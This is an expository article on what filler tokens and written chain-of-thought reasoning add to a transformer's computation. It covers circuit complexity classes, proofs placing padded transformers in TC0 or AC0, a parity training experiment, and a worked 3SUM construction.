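# Filler tokens and written reasoning on sequential problems

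## What filler tokens and written reasoning each add to a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and repeatedly produces the next piece of it. Most are transformers, which process all the pieces of a text in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer can answer a question immediately or process some extra text first. That text may be reasoning, which the model writes out step by step and then uses, or filler, such as a row of dots, which carries no information about the question.

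Each filler token, such as a dot, gives a transformer another position to compute in, which helps with some problems. Filler tokens don't add sequential steps. Those steps matter for a question such as where a ball ends up after a long series of swaps between cups, if the only way to find out is to follow the swaps in order. Written reasoning does add sequential steps, because of how a transformer passes information around.

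### Positions, layers and the forward pass

The model splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks) and numbers their positions. At each position it holds a vector (a list of numbers) that initially encodes the token and its position. Each layer in turn then updates the vectors.

Each transformer layer applies attention and then a small feed-forward network. For position *t*, attention compares the vector there with the vectors at all positions up to and including *t*, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the corresponding weighted average to the vector at *t*. Because the weights depend on the contents of the vectors, attention can fetch one item from far back in the text or average over thousands of positions at once. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Models that generate text use causal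 attention, so information never flows from a later position to an earlier one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write this out as an algorithm close to that of the GPT models. Let $h_t^{(k)}$ be the vector at position $t$ after layer $k$, with $h_t^{(0)}$ the starting vector. Then, in condensed form,

$$h_t^{(k)} = F_k\big(h_1^{(k-1)},\ h_2^{(k-1)},\ \dots,\ h_t^{(k-1)}\big)$$

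where $F_k$ stands for the attention and feed-forward steps of layer $k$. After the top layer, $L$, an output step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model emits one of them. One trip from the starting vectors to this output is a forward pass.

The depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and its width is the amount of work that can happen in parallel. In a forward pass, the number of layers sets the depth, and the width grows with the number of positions because each position adds a column of $L$ vectors.

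### What a dot adds and what a written token adds

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can answer a question. With an immediate answer, no tokens come between the question and the answer. With a chain of thought (CoT), the model generates intermediate text and reads it back before answering. With filler tokens, the question is followed by extra tokens that are the same for every question, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 50. Other researchers call these tokens "padding" or, where the model has a special token for the purpose, "pause tokens". According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), pause tokens make the computation wider, while a chain of thought makes it deeper.

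By the formula above, a dot can build on an earlier dot's partial work but not on its finished result, and each such handover uses up a layer. In a four-layer model, for example, layer 3 at the second dot can use what the first dot held after layer 2. The first dot's finished result, the one after layer 4, could only feed into a layer 5, which the model doesn't have.

A short recurrence makes the point exact. Let $p(t,k)$ be the length, in layers, of the longest chain of dependent steps that ends at position $t$ after layer $k$. A token that comes with the question, or a dot that the experimenter inserts, needs no computation to produce, so $p(t,0)=0$. Each layer adds one step to the longest chain below it:

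$$p(t,k) = 1 + \max_{u \le t}\, p(u,k-1)$$

It follows that $p(t,k)=k$ at every position, so the answer comes out at depth $L$ however many dots there are.

The model computes a generated token from the top-layer vector at the previous position, then feeds that token into the bottom layer at the next position. The chain therefore continues from $p(t,0)=p(t-1,L)$ instead of starting at zero. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to 0, since a value that had reached the top layer is available at the bottom again and can pass through all the layers once more. With $T$ written tokens, the longest chain is $L(T+1)$.

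Suppose the four-layer model is given a ten-token question. It emits the first written token at depth 4. That token is the input at position 11, so the second comes out at depth 8, the third at depth 12, and the answer at depth 16. If three dots replace the written tokens, the answer comes out at depth 4.

| | Positions | Vectors computed | Longest dependent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 10 | 40 | 4 layers |
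| Three filler tokens | 13 | 52 | 4 layers |
| Three written tokens | 13 | 52 | 16 layers |

The middle column assumes that the model stores the vectors of earlier positions instead of recomputing them, as is normal. Filler and writing then use the same number of vectors, so a chain of thought also supplies the width that the same number of dots would. The two differ in three links, each running from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. Writing takes longer, however, because the written tokens have to come one by one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a computer can process all 13 positions together with filler, because the filler tokens are known in advance.

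When a transformer writes a token, the choice of token is the only information that passes from the top layer back to the bottom. A choice among 150,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the vector at a single position has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or about 18,000 bits. Later positions can still use attention to read the full vectors of earlier ones, but only layer by layer, as they can with filler dots.

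Li and colleagues prove that one bit per written token is enough, so seventeen is plenty. Their construction computes any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates by writing the value of one gate per token. At each position, the starting vector stores what kind of gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values from the question or from earlier in the chain, the feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes the result, a 0 or a 1, as its next token. With $T$ written tokens, a model with a fixed number of layers can compute any circuit of $T$ gates, even one in which each gate depends on the one before. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

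The count of $L$ serial steps for a single pass assumes the standard wiring. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) compares several other designs. In a recurrent network, each position passes a state to the next position within the same layer, so a path can run up through $L$ layers and across $T$ tokens, and a row of dots would lengthen it. For some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, an equivalent parallel calculation exists, so the real gain in depth is modest. Latent-reasoning models feed the top-layer vector back into the bottom layer with no token in between. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) adds looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times per token. Looping $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$, with or without dots. If the loops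 also share their stored vectors across depths, the path grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so dots would add serial steps.

Even a standard transformer layer takes more than one sequential step, because attention sums one term per position, and adding $T$ terms in pairs takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore put the depth of a pass at the order of $L(\log T + \log D)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the number of entries in a vector. By this measure, filler tokens add a little depth, because doubling the number of positions adds one round of addition per layer.

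### Repeated questions and self-chosen dots

Some experimenters repeat the question instead of adding dots. The repeated tokens vary with the question, so they don't strictly meet the definition of filler, though Pfau and colleagues count them as such. They behave like filler because copying takes no computation, their starting vectors hold nothing that the first copy did not already hold, and the longest path stays at $L$.

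A second copy of the input may still help more than dots do, because of causal attention. If a long document comes before a question about it, the model computes the document's columns without any information from the question. In a second copy placed after the question, every column can use it. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a more general result for an idealised transformer: a causal model with $L$ layers can reproduce a model of the same depth without the causal restriction if it gets $L \cdot n$ blank tokens for an input of length $n$, or 40 blanks for ten tokens and four layers. The blanks form $L$ blocks of $n$. At each layer, a block reads the block before it, which holds the previous layer's result for the whole input. The gain comes entirely from the information each column can use, since the blanks add no depth.

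The other borderline case is a model that generates its own dots until it stops. These dots do depend on the computation, since each comes from a top-layer result and enters at the bottom. A strict count of the path therefore gives 16 for three generated dots, the same as for three written words. But each dot conveys only that the model has not stopped yet. With at most three dots, there are four possible histories, or two bits in total.

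Filler tokens carry too little information to support a long serial computation, because the model doesn't need to generate them one at a time. We can instead run a single forward pass over the question followed by three dots, and read the model's output after the question and after each dot. These four outputs are exactly what the model would produce if it were generating, because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting the computation at earlier positions. The answer is the first output that is not a dot. One pass and a short search therefore replace four passes, and the same method works for a thousand dots.

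If the model can choose between a dot and a comma, however, the number of possible histories doubles with each token, reaching about a thousand after 10 tokens and about $10^{30}$ after 100. Li and colleagues use this count to show that very short chains add little. If the number of written tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. Longer chains have too many possible histories for a circuit of any feasible width to try them all, and a string of dots and commas can then serve as a full chain of thought written in two symbols, like the gate values above.

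### Circuits as a measure of problems

The limit of 4 against 16 applies to one procedure, and a problem may have several. Adding up 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 dependent steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds. A problem counts as serial only if no method is known or believed to exist that keeps the number of dependent steps from growing with the input. Theorists use circuits to identify these problems.

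A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor per gate, a circuit of depth $d$ runs in time proportional to $d$, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose circuit depth as their measure of serial computation. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. Size and depth are then functions of $n$. Polynomial size means at most $n^c$ gates, up to a constant factor, for some fixed $c$. Without a limit on size, depth would not be a useful measure, because a lookup table with an entry for every possible input can solve any problem in few steps.

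| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | adding two *n*-bit numbers |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | parity: is the number of 1s in a string odd? |
| NC1 | grows as log *n* | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | working out whether a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true |
| P | no limit | any of these | circuit value: what does a given circuit output on a given input? |

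All four classes allow only circuits of polynomial size. P also requires that a single efficient procedure can build the circuit for every $n$, which makes it the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Without this requirement the class is called P/poly, which Li and colleagues match with chains of thought of polynomial length.

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits of these gates can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, in parallel, although the obvious method is to read the bits from left to right and switch between even and odd at every 1. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test whether there are at least *k* ones, and a circuit can run this test for every *k* at once. The number of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd *k*, the test for *k* passes and the test for *k* + 1 fails.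 One layer of ANDs and a final OR can check this, so the circuit has the same depth for 5 bits as for 5 million. Attention plays much the same part in a transformer as a majority gate does here, because it averages over all positions in one step. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers of modest precision can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of majority gates. Pfau and colleagues note that this remains true when the transformer is given polynomially many filler tokens.

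A model with 60 layers may well solve short instances of a serial problem in one pass. The complexity classes describe what happens as the instances get longer while the number of layers stays at 60.

Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are procedures that rewrite every input of a problem A as an input of a problem B with the same answer. For example, majority reduces to sorting because the answer is the bit just past the halfway point once the bits are sorted with the 1s first. The rewritten input can be at most polynomially longer than the original, and the rewriting must be easy, since otherwise it could solve A itself. For classes below NC1, "easy" usually means computable in AC0. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

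If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve even one NC1-complete problem, they could solve every problem in NC1, because each one can be converted to the complete problem by a constant-depth reduction. TC0 and NC1 would then be the same class. Composing a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete, which is why that problem appears so often in work on transformers.

### Which separations have proofs

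Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but only the step from AC0 to TC0 is known to be a real increase. Parity is in TC0, and a proof from the 1980s showed that it is not in AC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the claim that TC0 is smaller than NC1 as widely believed but unproven, and lists products in groups such as the rearrangements of five objects among the natural candidates for a proof. According to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists proving superpolynomial lower bounds against general TC0 circuits as a central open problem, and strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

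How strongly we can claim that written reasoning beats filler depends on the transformer's arithmetic precision. Li and colleagues show that if a transformer rounds every intermediate number to a fixed number of bits, a single pass stays within AC0, even with polynomially many filler tokens, because these only lengthen the circuit's input. Such a transformer provably cannot compute parity on long enough strings in a single pass, with or without filler, but it can with a chain of thought that writes one token per bit. If precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a single pass can reach TC0, which includes parity. The advantage of written reasoning on harder problems then rests on the conjecture that those problems lie outside TC0.

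## What filler tokens can compute: the constant-depth problems

With polynomially many filler tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0. As noted above, such a transformer cannot solve problems outside TC0. When Pfau and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had shown that filler tokens let it solve every problem in TC0, or even every problem in the smaller class AC0. Two papers proved this for TC0 in 2025, one starting from logic and the other from circuits.

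Logarithmic precision means that for an input of $n$ tokens, every number in the model has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. This is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a position in the input, which is about 10 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million.

### Why filler stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the upper bound by turning a transformer into a threshold circuit, one component at a time. (The circuit's gates are the at-least-$k$ tests from the earlier parity example.)

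A circuit can compute most components with lookup tables. The feed-forward network at one position reads one vector, which can take at most $2^{k \log_2 n} = n^k$ values if it has $k \log_2 n$ bits. The circuit can use one AND gate to detect each value, and one OR gate for each output bit to combine the AND gates of the values for which that bit is 1. It has constant depth and polynomially many gates, whatever function the network computes. The same method works for the score that attention gives to a pair of positions, and for multiplying, dividing and exponentiating numbers of this length.

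The averaging step in attention is harder because it combines $n$ numbers, which together have too many possible values for a table, so the circuit uses threshold gates. Suppose there are 1,000 whole numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. The circuit first rewrites each number in unary, so that 700 becomes 700 ones followed by 323 zeros. The sum is then the count of ones among 1,023,000 bits. One threshold gate for each $k$ tests whether there are at least $k$ ones, and the sum is the largest $k$ whose test passes. That takes about a million gates. For longer inputs, the number of gates grows polynomially and the depth stays the same.

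Connecting these pieces in the order the transformer applies them gives a circuit for the whole forward pass. If one layer takes circuit depth $d$, $L$ layers take depth $L \cdot d$, however long the input is. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers with polynomially many bits. Lookup tables for such numbers would be too large, so the proof uses known threshold circuits for arithmetic on long integers.

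Pfau and colleagues added filler to this argument in one step. If the circuit for $N$ tokens has $N^k$ gates, then $n^c$ filler tokens after an input of length $n$ give

$$N^k = (n + n^c)^k \le (2n^c)^k = 2^k\, n^{ck},$$

which is still polynomial in $n$, because $c$ and $k$ are constants. Suppose the circuit has $N^3$ gates and the input has 100 tokens. Without filler that makes a million gates. With 10,000 filler tokens it makes about $10^{12}$. The depth is $L \cdot d$ in both cases.

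The number of filler tokens has to stay polynomial in the input length $n$, because $2^n$ of them could hold a lookup table with an entry for every possible input.

If certain conjectures hold, such as TC0 being smaller than P, the upper bound means that a transformer can't solve many familiar problems on long inputs, with or without filler tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 list of such problems includes solving systems of linear equations, parsing a text with an arbitrary grammar, and deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

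For one problem, computing the permanent of a square matrix, filler's limits can be proved without a conjecture. The permanent is calculated by taking every way of picking one entry from each row and column, multiplying the picked entries, and adding up the products. A 1999 theorem shows that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can't compute it if a very simple procedure has to generate the circuits. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how successive proofs narrowed the upper bound on transformers to circuits of this kind. A transformer that uses the same weights at every input length therefore provably fails to compute the permanent on long enough inputs, even with polynomially many filler tokens. This doesn't show that written reasoning can do more than filler, because a chain of thought of polynomial length can only solve problems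 in P, and theorists believe that the permanent is outside P too.

### One filler token for each assignment

In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal start from a description of TC0 in logic. A formula can describe a property of a text with variables that range over its positions. For example,

$$\exists i\, \exists j\; \big(i < j \,\wedge\, a(i) \,\wedge\, b(j)\big)$$

is true of a text if the letter a occurs somewhere before the letter b. Besides "there is a position" ($\exists$) and "for every position" ($\forall$), formulas may contain a majority quantifier, which is true if most pairs of positions meet a condition. In 1990 Mix Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed that these formulas define exactly the problems in TC0, if a simple procedure must generate the circuits. A transformer that can evaluate any such formula can therefore solve any such problem.

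A formula with $k$ variables has $n^k$ possible assignments of positions to variables, and the construction adds one filler token for each. A filler token's place in the row determines its assignment, because its number, written in base $n$, has one digit for each of the $k$ variables. The model then evaluates the formula from the inside out. At every stage, each filler token stores which parts of the formula are true under its assignment.

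For the text "bacb", the formula above has two variables that each range over four positions, so the model gets 16 filler tokens. At the token for $i=2$, $j=4$, the model checks that $i<j$, and attention retrieves the letters at positions 2 and 4, which are a and b. The feed-forward network combines these three facts and records "true". The other 15 tokens record "false".

To evaluate the inner quantifier, $\exists j$, each filler token next averages the records of the four tokens that share its value of $i$. The average is 1/4 for the tokens with $i=2$ and 0 for the rest. The feed-forward network compares the average with $1/(2n)$, here 1/8, which separates "none" from "at least one". The tokens with $i=2$ now record "true". For the outer quantifier, each token does the same with the four tokens that share its $j$. That average is 1/4 for every token, so all 16 record that the formula is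 true. For $\forall$, the threshold is just below 1. For the majority quantifier, each token averages over all $n^2$ choices of two variables and compares the result with one half.

Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on the length of the text. The number of filler tokens grows with both the length of the text and the number of variables. A text of 100 tokens needs 10,000 filler tokens for two variables and a million for three. 3SUM, the subject of the next section, is a question about three positions.

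Pfau and colleagues had already suggested using $n^k$ filler tokens for $k$ nested quantifiers. But the standard logic for TC0 includes an operation that reads a single binary digit of a position's number, and it wasn't clear that a transformer could do this in general. The version with majorities over pairs doesn't need that operation.

The proof uses an idealised form of attention, which gives all its weight to the positions with the highest score and splits it evenly among ties. This lets a filler token average over exactly the tokens that share its $j$. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, so a trained model can only approximate the ideal. It can come close at a given length, but the approximation fails on long enough inputs if the model's parameters stay the same.

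### One filler token for each gate and wire

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, Charles London and Varun Kanade represent each gate and each wire of the circuit with its own filler token. The position code, the part of a token's starting vector that depends only on where the token sits, specifies which gate or input each wire comes from and which wires lead into each gate.

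Two transformer layers then compute one level of the circuit. In the first, each wire's token uses attention to copy the value at the wire's source. In the second, each gate's token averages the values on its input wires, and the feed-forward network compares the average with the gate's threshold.

Parity of three bits shows how this works. The circuit has two levels. On the first are three gates, $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$, where $G_k$ outputs 1 if the input has at least $k$ ones. A single gate on the second level outputs 1 if $G_1 - G_2 + G_3$ is at least 1. There are four gates and twelve wires, hence 16 filler tokens, and the transformer needs four layers. On the input 101:

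1. Nine wire tokens copy the input bits, three for each of the first-level gates.
2. Each gate token finds an average of 2/3. $G_1$ and $G_2$ become 1 and $G_3$ becomes 0.
3. Three wire tokens copy these values, with a minus sign on the one from $G_2$.
4. The last gate token averages 1, −1 and 0, gets 0, and outputs 0: the number of ones is even.

For $n$ bits, the same circuit needs $(n+1)^2$ filler tokens and still only four layers. Any other threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size works in the same way, so the construction covers all of TC0.

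This needs numbers whose precision grows with the input. London and Kanade also treat constant precision, where each number has the same few bits regardless of input length and totals that are too large stop at a maximum. With four bits on either side of the point, the maximum is just under 16. Sixteen ones and a thousand ones then add up to the same total, so a gate's token can no longer count. It can still detect whether any of its wires holds a 1, because the smallest weight that attention assigns is large enough to survive rounding. This is enough to compute an OR gate, and an AND gate is an OR gate with its inputs and output flipped. The result is that, with constant precision and polynomially many filler tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in AC0. This depends on totals stopping at the maximum. If they wrapped around to the bottom of the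 range, the model could count remainders, which AC0 circuits can't do.

| | Logic construction | Circuit construction |
|---|---|---|
| A filler token stands for | an assignment of positions to $k$ variables | a gate or a wire |
| Filler tokens | on the order of $n^k$ | number of gates plus number of wires |
| Layers | one per level of nesting | two per level of the circuit |
| The problem is stored in | the weights | mainly the position codes |
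| Across input lengths | one model for all | a separate model for each |

London and Kanade note that ordinary 32-bit numbers have more than $\log_2 n$ bits at any realistic input length, so TC0 describes a full-precision model. Operators now often run models with their numbers cut to 8, 4 or fewer bits, and AC0 may describe these models better. Models lose the extra power of TC0 mainly when their vectors lose precision. If only the weights do, the model can still reach TC0, provided that its feed-forward networks can compare numbers exactly.

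### Filler against depth

Filler is sufficient for TC0, but this doesn't show that it is necessary. For constant precision, London and Kanade prove that transformers without filler can't solve all the problems that transformers with filler can. Without filler, a transformer that reads $n$ tokens can be simulated by a circuit with about $n^k$ gates, where $k$ is the same for all such transformers. Whatever $k$ is, AC0 contains functions that need more gates than that. With filler, the model can have as many gates as the function needs.

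This proof allows a separate, arbitrarily chosen model for each input length. If one efficient procedure has to generate all the models, the proof holds only for a fixed number of layers and needs quasi-polynomially many filler tokens. An example of such a number is $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n = 1{,}000$ input tokens. There is no proof for logarithmic precision. The best lower bounds on the number of wires in a deep threshold circuit are only slightly above $n$, but a circuit that simulates a single attention layer has about $n^2$ wires.

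Nor can filler make up for missing layers. London and Kanade prove, for constant precision, that for every number of layers $l$ there is a larger number $m$ such that $m$ layers with polynomial filler compute functions that $l$ layers with polynomial filler can't. The proof has three steps:

1. By the upper bound, AND/OR circuits of some constant depth $l'$ and polynomial size can simulate every $l$-layer transformer with polynomial filler.
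2. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that for every depth there are functions that polynomial-size circuits one level deeper can compute and circuits of that depth can't. Typical examples alternate OR and AND: is there an $i$ such that for every $j$ there is a $k$, and so on. Some function of this kind needs depth $l'+1$.
3. The gate-and-wire construction computes that function with $2(l'+1)$ layers.

So even with any polynomial amount of filler, the $l$-layer model cannot compute some functions that a deeper model of fixed size can. The lemma doesn't imply that one extra layer always lets a model compute more, and $m$ may be much larger than $l$. A version for logarithmic precision would need lower bounds for threshold circuits that nobody has yet proved.

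Håstad's work also shows roughly how much extra width is needed to make up for less depth. An AND/OR circuit of depth $d$ needs roughly $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates to compute the parity of $n$ bits, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For a million bits, the exponent is about 1,000 at depth 3 and about 100 at depth 4, so the extra level reduces the width by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Replacing that level with filler tokens would take far more than polynomially many dots.

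### Learning parity with two layers

London and Kanade tested whether a small transformer could learn to use filler. They trained a model with two layers, four attention heads and 32 numbers per vector to output the parity of random bit strings. The strings were 20, 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 bits long, with 500,000 for training and 50,000 for testing at each length. The results are averages over three runs.

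There were three conditions: an immediate answer with causal attention, an immediate answer with bidirectional attention, and causal attention with $n$ filler tokens after a string of $n$ bits. The general construction uses $(n+1)^2$ filler tokens and four layers, but here $n$ tokens and two layers are enough because a filler token can average the input bits directly, without separate tokens for the wires.

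When the researchers trained on the final answer alone, no version did better than guessing at any length. They then added hints, which are extra training targets at intermediate positions. The target for the $j$-th filler token was whether the string has at least $j$ ones, as in the first level of the parity circuit. The model with two-way attention had the same targets at its input positions. The causal model without filler couldn't compute them, because only its last position can attend to the whole string, so its target at position $j$ was the parity of the first $j$ bits.

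With these hints, the causal model without filler dropped to chance accuracy by the time strings were 100 bits long. The model with two-way attention stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with filler did better still. Much of filler's benefit here therefore seems to come from giving the model positions that can attend to the whole input. London and Kanade attribute the rest to having separate positions for intermediate results.

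The comparison isn't entirely even because the causal model without filler had to learn different targets, each itself a parity problem, so some of its failure may come from the hints. The experiment is also weak evidence about models that get no hints, because the filler became useful only after the researchers had worked out a parallel algorithm and trained the model on the algorithm's intermediate values.

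### Repeating the layers

Filler combined with more depth lets transformers solve problems beyond TC0. A looped transformer can repeat its layers more times on longer inputs while keeping the same weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that with polynomial filler and on the order of $(\log n)^d$ repetitions, for $d \ge 1$, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$. This class is defined like TC0 but allows circuit depth on the order of $(\log n)^d$. For 1,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 10, so $d=1$ means about 10 repetitions and $d=2$ about 100.

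One direction follows from the upper bound above, because a constant-depth circuit simulates one run of the block and a stack of copies simulates the loop. For the other direction, a looped block of two layers is enough to evaluate a circuit whose description is part of the input. In the first layer, each token that names one of a gate's inputs fetches that input's value if the model has already computed it. In the second, each gate whose inputs all have values computes its own value. Each repetition completes one more level of the circuit, so a circuit of depth $\ell$ takes $\ell$ repetitions.

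Every problem in TC$^d$ reduces to evaluating a circuit of this kind, so the transformer only needs to carry out the reduction first. It uses a separate block of filler tokens to compute each token of the rewritten input, and it computes all the blocks in parallel. Later layers use only the last token of each block as the new input.

With about $\log n$ repetitions of its layers, a model with filler can also evaluate logical formulas, multiply long sequences of matrices, decide whether two points in a network are connected, recognise the sentences of a context-free grammar, and compose permutations of five objects. Under standard conjectures, none of these problems is in TC0, the class that limits the same model when its number of layers is fixed. The repetitions let the model carry out steps that depend on earlier ones, using the room that the filler provides. Allowing about $(\log n)^d$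 repetitions for any constant $d$ extends the reach to NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth $(\log n)^d$ for some $d$. A chain of thought of polynomial length reaches P, which is a larger class unless NC and P are equal.

Recurrent layers are another source of depth. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that mix attention with recurrent layers. With filler, these models can solve every problem in NC1, while transformers with filler remain in TC0.

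### Which assumptions matter

Results about what transformers can compute often change with small details of the mathematical model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, lists depth, width, precision, positional encoding and input length among the resources on which a transformer's abilities critically depend. Polynomial filler makes the picture simpler. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked through the combinations and found that precision and depth are the main factors:

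| | Constant precision | Precision that grows with $\log n$ or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | AC0 | TC0 |
| Layers repeated about $(\log n)^d$ times | AC$^d$ | TC$^d$ |

AC$^d$ is TC$^d$ without threshold gates. The table holds for both ordinary and idealised attention, and for vectors of any length up to polynomial, as long as each vector has at least about $\log_2 n$ bits in total, which the model needs to distinguish all its positions. For example, labelling a million positions takes 20 bits, which can be twenty one-bit entries or a single 20-bit entry. As inputs grow, however, a model that adds entries at fixed precision stays in AC0, while one that adds precision with a fixed number of entries reaches TC0. Extra precision can therefore replace extra entries, but even polynomially many low-precision entries can't replace precision, because a number with a fixed number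 of bits can't hold an unlimited count.

In these results, ordinary attention exactly reproduces idealised attention if the model can adjust how sharply attention focuses as inputs get longer. It is not known whether ordinary attention can do this with one set of weights for every input length.

A further assumption is uniformity, which concerns how the models for different input lengths relate to each other. With no restriction, the model for length $N$ could store whether the $N$-th computer program ever halts, a question that no algorithm can answer in general. Svete and colleagues require that one procedure with very little memory can build every model. With a fixed number of layers, this rule gives the version of TC0 whose circuits such a procedure can build. Merrill and Sabharwal's stricter rule, one set of weights for every length, gives a version that may be smaller. When the layers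 repeat, the two rules give the same class.

Svete and colleagues also conjecture that transformers without filler, whose vectors have on the order of $\log n$ bits, cannot solve some problems in AC0 or TC0, unless a widely believed claim about circuit sizes is false. If they are right, filler is necessary at the higher level of precision as well as the lower one.

These results establish what a model could compute with suitable weights, but not whether training would find those weights. The proofs also assume fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and use rounding to turn small differences into yes-or-no decisions. Real models mostly compute in floating point, and Svete and colleagues warn that their upper bounds in particular may not carry over. The minimum amount of filler a given problem needs is also unknown. The general recipe uses one token for every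 gate and wire, or 10,201 tokens for the parity of 100 bits, while London and Kanade's trained model used 100.

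## 3SUM: a hard problem that dots can solve

In 2024, before the proofs above existed, Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to use filler tokens. Tests of commercial models had found no gain from filler. Either transformers could not use it, or it doesn't help with the kind of questions tested. The researchers therefore trained small transformers from scratch on 3SUM, a problem that takes a lot of computation but few dependent steps.

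### The task

Each 3SUM problem is a list of $n$ entries, and each entry is a row of $d$ digits. The model has to say whether any three different entries add up to zero, digit by digit, if we keep only the last digit of each total. Formally, it has to decide whether

$$\exists i\,\exists j\,\exists k:\quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}$$

for three different positions $i$, $j$ and $k$.

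One way to solve 3SUM for the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27 is to add each pair and look for a third entry that brings the total to 00. The sums don't carry, so C and D give 90, since 7 + 2 is 9 and 3 + 7 is 10, which leaves 0.

| Pair | Sum | Third entry needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A, C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A, D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B, C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
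| B, D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C, D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

B, C and D add up to 00, so the answer is "true". The last three rows all lead to this triple, each from a different pair.

A list of $n$ entries has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. A list of 12 entries has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and a list of 100 has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The work grows quickly, but no row of the table depends on any other row. For a list of any length, three steps must be done in order: adding the pairs, looking for the third entries, and checking whether any row succeeded.

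### How dots can solve it, layer by layer

Suppose six dots follow the list, one for each row of the table. The position code of the fourth dot then stands for the pair B and C. Pfau and colleagues outline an algorithm that needs three layers:

1. Each dot adds its pair. Its attention gives half the weight to each of the two entries. The model receives an entry as a vector with a separate slot for every possible value of every digit, so the average of B and C has marks at 1 and 7 for the first digit and at 0 and 3 for the second. The feed-forward network converts these marks into the sum, 83.
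2. Each dot compares its sum with the whole list. For the fourth dot, attention has to pick out 27, which is D.
3. The answer position averages over the dots. If any of them holds a match, the average is above zero and the answer is "true".

Step 2 works because attention can search for a sum as well as for an exact copy. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, give a construction for matching pairs of numbers that uses cosines. Adapted to rows of digits, the score between a pair sum $s$ and an entry $x$ is

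$$\text{score}(s, x) = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \cos\frac{2\pi\,(s_r + x_r)}{10}.$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if the two digits add to 0 or 10. Because $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, the score is a sum of products, each with one factor from the dot and one from the entry, which is the only kind of comparison attention can make. For the fourth dot, with sum 83, the scores are −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, −1.81 for C and 2 for D. If the model multiplies all the scores by a large constant, nearly all the weight goes to D.

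Attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the list matches, so Sanford and colleagues add a blank token whose score equals that of a perfect match. The blank gets almost all the weight when there is no match and shares it otherwise, so the feed-forward network can tell the two cases apart. A dot must also exclude its own two entries. For example, the pair 50 and 00 sums to 50 and needs another 50, so the dot would wrongly match the 50 already in its pair. The entries include their positions in the list, so the dot can lower the scores of its own pair.

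The algorithm takes three layers for 4 entries and for 400. Only the number of dots changes, from 6 to 79,800.

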